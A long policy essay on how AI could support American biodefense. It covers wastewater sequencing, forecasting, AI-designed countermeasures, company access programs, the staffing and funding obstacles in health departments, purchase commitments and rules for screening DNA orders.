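No single organization runs American biosurveillance. In a typical wastewater program, a utility worker collects the sample, a state or commercial laboratory tests it, the health department interprets the result, and the CDC pays much of the bill. Most tests target particular viruses. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. It also produces millions of fragments, nearly all harmless, and AI is well suited to sorting them.

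The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is holding a contest, worth nearly $1 million, for algorithms that can find known and unknown threats in metagenomic data. In November it picked eight finalists, who will receive up to $10,000 each, according to Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026). The contest has more stages, so DHS is still a long way from a detector that a city could rely on.

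Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that DHS's research directorate has made biosurveillance one of its three main priorities and promises "large investments". The directorate plans to hire staff for the work and is considering new test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It already has boxes in New York's subway that typically hold about 16 detection technologies, all still under evaluation. One of its advisers said that no single technology would solve the problem.

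If one of those detectors found something, officials in New York would have to decide whether to close a station. DHS can supply equipment and advice, but it doesn't run the subway or the city's hospitals.

Forecasting is already more centralized. The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which opened in 2022, estimates whether common respiratory epidemics are growing in each state and funds university groups to develop better methods. The CDC also combines many teams' forecasts of hospital admissions, because the combined forecast is usually more reliable than any one team's.

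AI can already compete with these teams. In 2025 Google researchers had an AI system write forecasting programs and tested them on past COVID-19 data. Fourteen of the programs beat the CDC's combined forecast of hospital admissions. But COVID-19 had by then produced years of data. In the first weeks of a new disease, models have little data to learn from, and testing more patients may be the best way to improve forecasts. According to a presentation to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, existing disease models also could not adjust well to different places, populations or variants.

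A hospital that expects 40% more patients next month still has to find enough nurses to treat them. Forecasts help most when officials have spare staff or supplies to move, but in a severe pandemic every region may be short at once.

### Designing drugs and vaccines

AI is making its clearest progress in countermeasure design. Anthropic had its Mythos 5.1 model design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. One target came from Nipah, a virus that kills a large share of the people it infects.

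A higher success rate saves physical work too. If each design has an independent 10% chance of working, a laboratory has to make and test 22 for a 90% chance of at least one success. At 50%, it needs only four. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, points out that the same improvement lets small teams make progress at low cost, whether they are attackers or drug designers, though he expects the cures to arrive before the harms.

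Machines can do some of the testing. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, had GPT-5 design and carry out 36,000 experiments, according to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. But experts told NTI that most automated laboratories can automate only particular workflows and can't switch flexibly between tasks.

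Faster design doesn't always mean a much faster vaccine. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the vaccine that December. A perfect AI designer would have saved a few days out of 11 months. But scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses. For a less familiar virus, design could take much longer and AI could save much more time.

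Like Nabi, Kaelber thinks AI can't yet invent a new virus from scratch, though it can help people alter existing ones. He therefore wants defense to be built on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. If he is right, defenders can do much of the design work in advance, and their main problem in an emergency will be making and delivering the countermeasures.

### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

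OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine, in April 2026. In May it launched a program that gives vetted developers free access to the model to build biodefense tools, as described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Developers anywhere can apply. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US agencies and allied governments with public health or biodefense missions.

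The first partners were at an early stage when OpenAI announced the program:

| Partner | Intended use | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Screening DNA orders | Looking forward to testing the model |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory | Choosing promising countermeasures and linking design to experiments | Examining how AI could help |
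| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Screening altered enzymes for treatments and for assessing new threats | Intended to build the model into its platform |
| CEPI, the vaccine partnership | Developing vaccines faster, including for Ebola | Receiving access |

None of these partners had yet described a tool in routine use. CEPI and the two laboratories are sensible first users because they already have scientists who can check the model's answers and act on the good ones, for example by testing a protein. None of the four partners would interview patients in an American city or hand out drugs there.

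OpenAI followed this in June with a broader plan, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It has five parts:

1. Give vetted defenders access to advanced models.
2. Speed up the development of countermeasures.
3. Build earlier warning systems.
4. Improve diagnostics, preparedness and response.
5. Measure whether AI is reducing the risk.

OpenAI writes that it "does not view biodefense as a technology problem alone", acknowledging that progress depends on laboratories, factories, clinics, health agencies and public trust. It wants its warning tools to support existing institutions rather than replace them. It also wants governments to choose the priorities, pay for testing, expand manufacturing, make AI easier to buy and turn successful trials into lasting services. OpenAI would supply the model and some help, and governments would do most of the expensive work.

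OpenAI has since made the model easier to get. On September 11 it ended the research preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices from October 5, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). In mid-October it added sponsored access for university laboratories, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. By the end of October it had a newer version. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) reports that version's safety tests.

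More users don't necessarily mean better biodefense. In its June plan, OpenAI itself called for measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress". One useful test would be to give laboratories the same unidentified samples with and without the model, and compare their speed and error rates. Another would be to follow real alerts and see whether officials acted sooner.

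### Programs at Anthropic, Google and the British government

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on biology. In the public version, a less capable model answers questions about biological research. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled the program's first participants, all in the United States, and planned to admit more scientists there and abroad. The program is for life scientists in general, so enrollment figures would be of little use for measuring biodefense work.

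By July 2026, Google DeepMind had worked on more than 15 partnerships over 12 months with governments, biosecurity organizations and research groups (Google DeepMind, 2026). It aims to prevent misuse of its models and to help detect and respond to outbreaks. It was also giving trusted researchers and governments wider access to its models, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). For detection, it is using an AI agent called AlphaEvolve to speed up pathogen sequencing algorithms. Laboratories could benefit without learning to use AI themselves if the faster algorithms reach them as an update to software they already run.

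The largest public program so far may be British. In October the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will work first on early detection and countermeasures. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), its backing of up to £300 million consists of:

- £100 million from the government
- £100 million from OpenAI in computing and model credits, along with access to its models
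- up to £100 million from Anthropic in model credits, access and technical support

Two-thirds of the total is therefore not cash. If a laboratory scientist costs £80,000 a year, the government's £100 million could employ 250 of them for five years, but the companies' credits couldn't pay for any. The credits are still useful, since the lab would otherwise have to buy computing with its own money.

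The new lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the animal health agency and the defense science laboratory. Those agencies already deal with outbreaks and can use the lab's tools. A research group without such partners might build an excellent detector but have nobody to alert when it detected something.

In October, Anthropic began a cybersecurity program that provides engineers as well as models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks (Anthropic, 2026). The engineers help with the shortage of skills, which free credits can't address. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work with Project Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

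### Can health departments use these tools?

Developers in OpenAI's biodefense program use GPT-Rosalind through an API, so someone has to write software that sends requests to the model and handles its replies. The application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, also asks for a plan, a budget, a description of security controls and evidence that the team is ready. Public health teams are welcome to apply, but a university group with several engineers will find the form much easier to complete than a county with one epidemiologist. Anthropic's free code scanner similarly favors open-source projects that are already keeping up with their work.

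Ordinary chatbots require much less. A nurse could use one to translate a notice into Vietnamese, and an epidemiologist could use one to summarize 40 pages of new guidance. They may save a small department more time than a specialized biology model would, because few local staff regularly analyze proteins.

Poor data limit what either kind of tool can do. In 2020 the health department in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, received so many COVID-19 results by fax that pages piled up on the floor. Electronic reporting has improved since then, but departments often still keep data on different diseases in separate systems. A model can't detect that a patient in one database and a positive sample in another came from the same nursing home unless someone has linked the records.

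In *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, the American Society for Virology expects AI to speed up selected kinds of analysis while exposing "persistent weaknesses in data systems". AI could help repair some of those weaknesses, for example by reading faxes or matching misspelled names, but it can't recover a patient's address that the clinic never wrote down.

Privacy rules cause further delay. Federal law lets a hospital give patient information to a health department to control disease, but before the department puts those records into an AI service, it needs an agreement on who may see the data and how long the company keeps them. State law may add stricter rules for some medical conditions. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, because neighbors in a small county may recognize a 34-year-old dairy worker with a rare infection.

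Technical changes could make such agreements easier. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps large customers' data in cloud storage the customers control, so that by default their own staff do any human review for misuse. A state health agency might accept that more readily than sending patient records to an AI company. The agency would need its own cloud storage and people to run it, which many counties don't have.

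Buying the tool can also take months. A county may have to invite bids, review the product's security and get its board's approval. A federal grant may cover work on only one disease. Free access doesn't remove the need for a security review, and a department that builds its work around a free model may have to start paying if the sponsor ends the offer.

These obstacles matter most to departments that rely on one or two people who also have other jobs. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 made such departments more common. A national agency is less affected because it has lawyers, programmers and purchasing staff.

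### An unfamiliar sequence on a Friday night

In a hypothetical case, a worker at a treatment plant that serves 500,000 people collects a sample on Tuesday, and a laboratory finishes sequencing it on Friday. At nine that evening, software flags a piece of genetic material. Part of it matches a known respiratory virus, and the rest matches nothing that the virus normally carries.

To confirm a sequence detected in wastewater, a laboratory scientist first has to rule out contamination and software error, then sequence what remains of the sample. A quick test for the sequence requires short pieces of custom DNA, which may not arrive before Monday. Someone at the treatment plant also has to collect fresh samples, and perhaps open manholes upstream to find out which district the material came from. AI can design the test in minutes, but the other steps have to wait if the laboratory's only sequencing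 specialist is away for the weekend.

False alarms make this stage labor-intensive. If laboratories across the country sequence 1,000 samples a week and the software wrongly flags one in 200, the five weekly false alarms, at 40 hours of work each, would occupy five full-time staff. If a real attack happened once in 20 years, staff would chase about 5,200 false alarms for each real one, and they might well start to respond more slowly. Software that wrongly flagged only one sample in 2,000 would cut the work to half of one full-time job, so more accurate AI can substitute for staff at this stage.

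**Interpretation.** A virologist at the CDC or a university then has to work out what the sequence might do. It could come from a harmless virus that a gene-therapy laboratory uses, or from an animal virus from a slaughterhouse. A model such as GPT-Rosalind could compare the sequence with thousands of published genomes, suggest what the unfamiliar part does and list the innocent explanations. That might save a day of reading. But the sequence alone won't show whether anyone is ill, and an expert will want evidence from patients before telling a governor that the city is under attack.

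A laboratory that finds a strange sequence calls the state epidemiologist, who calls the local health officer and the CDC. If the sequence looks like the result of a deliberate act, someone also calls the FBI. State rules list the diseases that doctors and laboratories must report, but they may not cover a strange sequence that isn't linked to a patient. Software can send every notification at once, but people still have to respond and decide whether to alert others.

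Local epidemiologists investigate an outbreak by asking hospitals about unusual pneumonia cases and arranging for them to keep samples. CDC investigators can help, but they normally come at a state's invitation. If doctors find 50 patients with the virus, and each has ten contacts, the team might spend an hour and a half with each patient and 20 minutes with each contact, or about 240 hours in total. Six people working ten-hour days would need four days. In that time, an outbreak that doubles every three days would grow from 50 patients to about 125.

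**Public action.** A health officer can usually order infected people to isolate, and a governor can declare an emergency. The CDC can detain travelers who arrive from abroad or cross state lines, but only for diseases on a list that the president sets. AI can compare the likely effects of closing schools on Monday with those of closing them on Thursday, but officials must decide on incomplete evidence, and they will take the blame if they close schools for a harmless laboratory virus.

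An engineer whose company gets a security alert on the same Friday night has a much easier job. She can disconnect the server, test the patch on a copy, install it and restore the old version if it fails. She might have to wake her manager, but she doesn't need a governor's approval or the consent of half a million people. Slow patching suggests that many companies would still leave the alert until Monday, but a company can choose to have someone on call who is able to finish the job.

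Early access to a model is therefore more useful in cybersecurity than in biodefense. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, credits the early release of Mythos Preview with giving defenders time to find and strengthen exposed systems. A health department with early access to a biology model could improve its plans, but it couldn't vaccinate anyone against a virus that hadn't appeared yet.

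Attackers face physical limits as well. SecureBio notes that they have to acquire materials, use equipment and work within the constraints of a laboratory. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina discusses five cases in which people used Anthropic's Claude for work that could support biological weapons. The model helped them get knowledge faster, she writes, but somebody would still have had to grow and handle the pathogens. She expects that laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, and she expects AI to help defenders decipher a new virus, develop a vaccine and diagnose patients more quickly.

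Both attackers and defenders have slow work to do, but defenders have more because a contagious virus spreads without the attacker's help. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, conclude that AI speeds up offense much more than defense, because physical defenses don't improve as fast as computing. They add that there are no teams to deploy the useful measures that already exist.

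### Could a few central teams serve everyone?

Someone more hopeful about AI can reply that most health departments don't need their own sequencing experts. A national team could watch every laboratory's data, investigate the alerts and call a county only when there was something worth acting on, so the county wouldn't need an API, a programmer or a subscription.

Sharing staff this way greatly reduces the number of analysts needed. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If each of the 50 states kept its own sequencing analyst on duty around the clock, they would need about 250 in total. A national center with three analysts on duty at all times would need about 15. AI makes the smaller number more realistic, since each analyst could check far more samples.

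The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, has proposed an AI system that combines emergency-room records, wastewater results, air samples, pathogen genomes and clinical reports. The CDC already runs some of the systems that would supply this data. The proposal would also fund wastewater and air monitoring across the country, including rural areas, because a central team needs people to collect the samples it analyzes.

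Central teams could help poorer countries even more. At a National Academies workshop, one speaker argued that AI could transform disease surveillance in countries with few resources. Another said a detection system doesn't have to sample the whole population evenly, as long as it can investigate and take extra samples where the risk is high. AI could help choose those places. Several speakers also stressed local leadership. Residents may refuse to cooperate with an alert from a distant agency, especially if it closes their market.

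AI can also help the local investigators directly. If it transcribed their interviews and filled in the forms, each investigator might handle twice as many cases. That would be a large improvement in an ordinary year, but in an outbreak that doubles every three days, it would let the team keep up for only three more days. Quadrupling each investigator's capacity would let the team keep up for only six more days.

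Earlier detection helps the county much more. If a central team finds the same outbreak a week sooner, there will be about ten patients instead of 50. Interviewing them and their contacts would take about 48 hours of work, which six people could finish in a day. This is the best reason to think that a small number of experts with AI could make up for shortages elsewhere. But the benefit depends on the county having those six people and on somebody answering the call on Friday night. If nobody responds until Tuesday, there will be two and a half times as many patients.

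## Which policies could give biodefense steady buyers and operators?

One policy is unlikely to help both a company with no customer for its smallpox drug and a county with nobody to answer a Friday-night alert. The company needs a buyer who will pay before an emergency, and the county needs staff. A third problem is that people have little reason to take precautions that mostly protect others, so they need a legal duty to act.

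| Policy | What it supplies | Who pays | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | A buyer for a future product | Governments and charities | The company, which earns no subsidy if the product fails |
| Reserved factory capacity | A buyer for readiness | Governments | The company for staying ready, the agency for checking |
| Long monitoring contracts | A buyer and some staff | Federal and state governments | The contractor for results, health officials for acting on them |
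| Mandatory DNA screening | A duty to act | Suppliers and their customers | The supplier, and the regulator that tests it |
| Multi-year grants | Staff | Mostly the federal government | Health departments and the officials who oversee them |
| Shared regional teams | Staff | The governments that share them | Whoever the agreement puts in charge |
| Private gifts | Money, tools or computing | AI companies and philanthropies | The donor, but only to its own board |

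### Paying for a vaccine that doesn't exist yet

In an advance market commitment, sponsors promise to subsidize purchases of a future product, but only if it meets a published standard. In return, companies usually agree to keep selling the product at a low price after the subsidy runs out.

The hypothetical vaccine described earlier cost $500 million to develop but had an expected return of only $240 million, because it had a 30% chance of working and the disease had a 20% chance of spreading. Sponsors could close the gap by adding about $22 to the $20 price of each of the 200 million courses. They would pay this extra $4.3 billion only if the vaccine worked and people needed it, which has a 6% chance of happening, so the expected cost is $260 million, compared with an expected benefit to society of $6 billion.

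Sponsors could instead promise $867 million for a working vaccine whether or not the disease ever spreads. The expected cost is the same, and the company no longer has to gamble on an epidemic. But if the company sees only a 43% chance that the government will still honor the deal in eight years, the sum has to rise to about $2 billion. Sponsors can therefore save money by putting the funds where a later government can't take them back.

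The main real-world test involved pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines for poor countries, and the World Bank guaranteed the money. Companies received $7 a dose at first and at most $3.50 later. A company that promised to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the yearly target of 200 million, could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each accepted those terms in 2010.

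In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that companies had developed three pneumococcal vaccines under the scheme. More than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. To judge how much the scheme had contributed, the economists compared these vaccines with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such scheme. In the countries that the program served, pneumococcal vaccination caught up with the worldwide rate about five years sooner than rotavirus vaccination did. That is encouraging, but one comparison can't establish that the scheme caused the difference, and Kremer was assessing a scheme he had helped to invent.

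Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the fund was subsidizing two profitable companies whose prices were still too high. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India gained the World Health Organization's approval only at the end of 2019. Defenders of the scheme reply that the sponsors chose a vaccine that was nearly finished because they wanted companies to build factories for poor countries. If so, the scheme is decent evidence that a commitment can speed up supply, but much weaker evidence that one could persuade a company to invent a vaccine against a disease that may never spread.

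### What Operation Warp Speed did

In 2020, Operation Warp Speed combined promises to buy vaccines with upfront payments. Pfizer took no U.S. development money but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and a large order. The FDA authorized the two vaccines a week apart that December.

Supporters of purchase commitments point to Pfizer, and supporters of direct funding point to Moderna, but neither case isolates the effect of the policy. Pfizer's partner BioNTech had German government support, and both vaccines built on years of publicly funded research. High infection rates also let the trials finish quickly. Any company with a working vaccine could expect buyers worldwide, so Pfizer might well have gone ahead without the American order.

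The program's clearest contribution was taking on risks that companies would have avoided or postponed, such as making doses before trial results came in. It also backed several vaccines at once so it didn't depend on any one of them. Some bets failed, and the American public never received the vaccines from AstraZeneca or Sanofi.

Warp Speed was much better at buying vaccines than at getting them to people. Officials hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but clinics had given only about 3 million doses by then. State health officials had asked for more than $8 billion to prepare for the campaign but had received about $340 million. Congress provided the rest in late December, after the first shipments had arrived.

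### Contracts for readiness

A capacity contract pays a company for being able to make a certain number of doses a month by a certain date. Unlike a fixed price per dose, it gives the company a reason to be fast. Castillo and colleagues recommended such contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 the European Commission agreed to pay vaccine makers up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year, or about €0.50 per dose of capacity.

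*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Belfer Center report by Sherwood Randall, proposes a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve for the United States. It would give the government quick access to companies' design teams, computing power and factories in an emergency. The reserve is modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines pledge planes to the military for emergencies and get preference for government business in normal times. The military used the fleet to move troops to the Gulf in 1990.

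The comparison slightly overstates how easily factories can switch to emergency work. An airliner that carries tourists one month can carry soldiers the next, but a factory that makes cancer drugs has to change its equipment and satisfy regulators before it can make a vaccine. After Emergent's contaminated doses, a government would be foolish to pay for reserved capacity without requiring regular practice runs.

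Monitoring needs a steady buyer even more, because it has to run every week. A laboratory that spends $3 million on sequencing machines with a five-year life can charge $600,000 a year for them under a five-year contract. Under a one-year contract, it has to charge far more or risk losing money on the machines if the contract isn't renewed. Sherwood Randall wants Congress to authorize long-term federal partnerships with sequencing companies and laboratory networks, and to set in law how much of the country the system must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. Congress and the public could then tell whether the system was failing.

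The money would come through a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, with a multiyear budget, matching grants for states and cities, and emergency funds released automatically. Automatic release could save months. In February 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, and Congress took until the end of September to approve $1.1 billion.

The matching grants could give the least money to the weakest places. If the federal government adds a dollar to every dollar a state spends, a state that spends $5 million gets a $10 million program, while one that spends $500,000 gets a $1 million program. An outbreak is more likely to go unnoticed in the second state. Under Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes, the federal government pays a larger share of the costs in poorer states, and the trust fund could do the same.

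### Keeping people employed between emergencies

Federal money for US state public health laboratories rose from about $20 million in 2001 to $200 million in 2003, after the anthrax letters, then fell to about $70 million by 2008, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. It adds that laboratories couldn't use the extra money well because such large budget swings make it hard to keep skilled staff and equipment.

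A county that receives $100,000 a year for six years can employ one epidemiologist throughout. If she spends her first year learning the job, the county gets five years of experienced work. If it instead receives $300,000 a year for two years, it can hire three epidemiologists, but it gets only three years of experienced work and has no epidemiologist left if an outbreak comes in year five.

Congress has funded biodefense for more than a year at a time before. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to spend over ten years, to assure companies that the government would still be buying when their products were ready. It later moved some of the money to other programs, and when the ten years ended, BioShield went back to yearly budgets. Longer funding also weakens democratic control, since a new Congress can do less about a program that is performing badly. Regular public tests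 of each health department would help, such as timing how long it takes to answer an alert at night.

Small counties could also share staff. If ten counties each need an outbreak specialist for five weeks a year, one person can cover them all, as long as the outbreaks don't overlap. In a pandemic, all ten counties would need that person at once. Regional teams therefore suit local outbreaks and the first days of a larger one, when it can still be stopped.

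Sherwood Randall proposes Bio Emergency Services Teams that would hold regular exercises and draw on a national center for AI analysis. She also wants a dedicated biosecurity team at HHS to coordinate the federal agencies. State and local officials hold the power to close a school or isolate a patient, and neither group would automatically get it. The teams would need written agreements on who gives orders, preferably settled before an outbreak.

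### The law on DNA orders

Suppliers began screening DNA orders voluntarily. After scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private groups developed screening software for gene companies (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

A voluntary system penalizes careful companies. If screening costs $4 an order, a supplier that skips it can charge $4 less than a careful rival and make the same profit. When every supplier has to screen, they all have roughly the same cost and can pass most of it on to customers. This helps explain why American DNA makers have asked for regulation. Their leaders and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*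 (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter. Large companies may have a second motive, since they can handle the paperwork more easily than small competitors can. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to suit itself, among the challenges for such policies.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with verified software, check who the customer is,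 report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that the software has authorized.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the software, and HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases.

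The policy doesn't cover private buyers. A supplier with no federally funded customers can still skip screening and undercut the others. NTI also points out that a later administration could revise the policy and that NIST's duties depend on funding. Three bills on DNA screening are before Congress:

- **S. 3741**, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA or the machines to customers in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, and would audit suppliers and send them test orders at random. It would also arrange a way to compare suspicious orders across suppliers without exposing customers' private information, which could catch someone who splits a dangerous sequence among several companies. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January 2026, and it went to the Commerce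 Committee.
- **H.R. 10197** is a House bill on the same subject. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) records that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on its introduction in August.
- **H.R. 3029**, which the House passed in July, would only support voluntary standards, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. NTI wants lawmakers to merge the first two bills and pass the combined bill early in the new Congress.

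The penalties in S. 3741 may be too low to deter a large supplier. A company would owe at most $750,000 for a violation. One that handles 20,000 orders a month would save $960,000 a year by skipping a $4 check on each order. If a court treated a year of skipped checks as one violation, the savings would exceed the penalty, although the court could also order the company to stop.

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes a duty to screen. EU ministers settled their position on the accompanying directive in June, as reported in Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), but that directive covers genetically modified microorganisms and human organs. The screening rules are in the main regulation, which still had to be negotiated. Britain's October 2024 screening guidance recommends that suppliers check orders and customers but doesn't require it.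 Hopkins expects American rules to have some effect abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers who want American customers will have to meet them.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the journal Science, quotes biologists who welcomed the new US policy but saw several ways around it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that an attacker could order many DNA pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the policy doesn't require anyone to replace. Drew Endy of Stanford said NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Lawmakers can impose a duty on suppliers fairly cheaply, but someone still has to pay the people who test whether suppliers comply.

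Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If it succeeded, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have at least an 80% chance of being screened on the first try, and might be reported to the police, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could go to one of them. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore also want governments and suppliers to avoid revealing who would let an order through. They concede that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces.

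### Money from AI companies and philanthropies

Private donors can act faster than Congress and pay for jobs that no agency has taken on. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody in the world works full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines, and a donor could change that by paying one salary. Scharfman and Strahle give another example, the international office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, which has four staff and an annual budget of $2.2 million, about half the revenue of an average American McDonald's.

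Donors are less suited to jobs that have to continue for decades, because a foundation can change its priorities and an AI company can cut its gifts after a bad year. Residents can't vote out a donor who stops funding the county's laboratory, as they could a mayor who closed it. Gifts from AI companies also create a conflict of interest if they pay the people who judge whether those companies' models are dangerous.

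A compulsory levy would be steadier. Charging an AI company 0.1% of $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, enough to run two of the $20 million surveillance laboratories in the earlier example. A levy would also make the companies bear some of the risk they create for others, and elected officials could decide how to spend the money. Companies would correctly object that they were also paying for defense against natural diseases, but other taxpayers pay for that too.

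### Is defensive acceleration a plan?

Many of these proposals belong to a strategy called defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the development of protective technologies so that they are ready before the threats they protect against. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized it in 2023. Its supporters doubt that governments can hold back AI or biotechnology for long, and would rather make attacks fail.

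In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former senior policymakers, made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense. It asked for investment in six areas:

1. Surveillance and forecasting across human, animal, plant and environmental data
2. Diagnostics, countermeasure discovery and response planning
3. Forensic tools to work out where a pathogen came from
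4. Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated sequences
5. Secure facilities for testing AI models before release
6. Screening that adapts to new threats at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and benchtop machines

The Commission gave no costs for the items on its list. It called on governments at all levels, industry and international partners to invest together, but didn't assign the tasks to particular agencies. The list is a reasonable guide to what to build, but a health department couldn't tell from it who would operate the forecasting system or pay for it in its fifth year.

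In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange supports the strategy but considers this its weak point. He divides the work into three steps: choose the areas that matter most, develop technologies there that favor defenders, and make sure that defenders use them. He finds the third the most neglected. Researchers often announce that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether any vaccine developer needs it, or whether it is better than what developers already have.

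Moulange considers protein design neutral between attackers and defenders because the same methods could help design a treatment or make a disease worse. He thinks attackers already have the advantage in biology, so helping both sides equally isn't enough. He prefers forensic tools that trace an engineered pathogen to a laboratory, which don't help attackers and might deter anyone who fears retaliation. Sherwood Randall proposes turning an American intelligence research program on detecting engineered DNA into a permanent service, which would give such a tool an operator.

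To improve the third step, Moulange wants developers to confirm demand first, give defenders early access to prototypes, and run randomized trials of how much the tools help them. He complained that colleagues in pandemic preparedness had no special access to the best AI models. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense and similar programs have since addressed part of that complaint, but they have not provided the proof he wants that access makes defenders faster.

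Another criticism is that cheaper defensive technology doesn't make anyone safer unless somebody buys it. A school might gain $8,000 a year from cleaner air, mostly because fewer teachers fall ill. It wouldn't buy equipment that costs $20,000 a year, or even $10,000, but it and similar schools would buy at $7,000. An inventor could therefore cut the price substantially for years without preventing any infections. At $10,000, a subsidy of just over $2,000 a year would persuade the school to buy.

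Better defenses can also help an aggressor. A government may hesitate to release a contagious weapon because the disease could spread to its own people, and a good vaccine removes that fear. Scharfman and Strahle note that the Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its own population while turning smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons. A rival that sees a country stockpiling vaccines may also suspect an attack and prepare one of its own. Critics conclude that treaties, alliances and intelligence work deserve at least as much attention as inventions.

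Supporters can answer that the prices of useful technologies sometimes fall far enough. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today, and without that drop nobody would propose routinely sequencing a city's sewage. They can also point out that diplomacy does little to restrain a lone terrorist, and that clean air and early detection work against natural outbreaks regardless of what hostile governments intend. Sherwood Randall goes further with "deterrence by resilience", the idea that strong defenses discourage attacks because an enemy who expects to fail has less reason to try.

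Her argument is more convincing when applied to governments that want a military advantage than to people who simply want to kill. In both cases, it depends on defenses that already work. A vaccine that exists only as a promising design won't discourage anyone, and neither will a detector whose alerts nobody answers at night.
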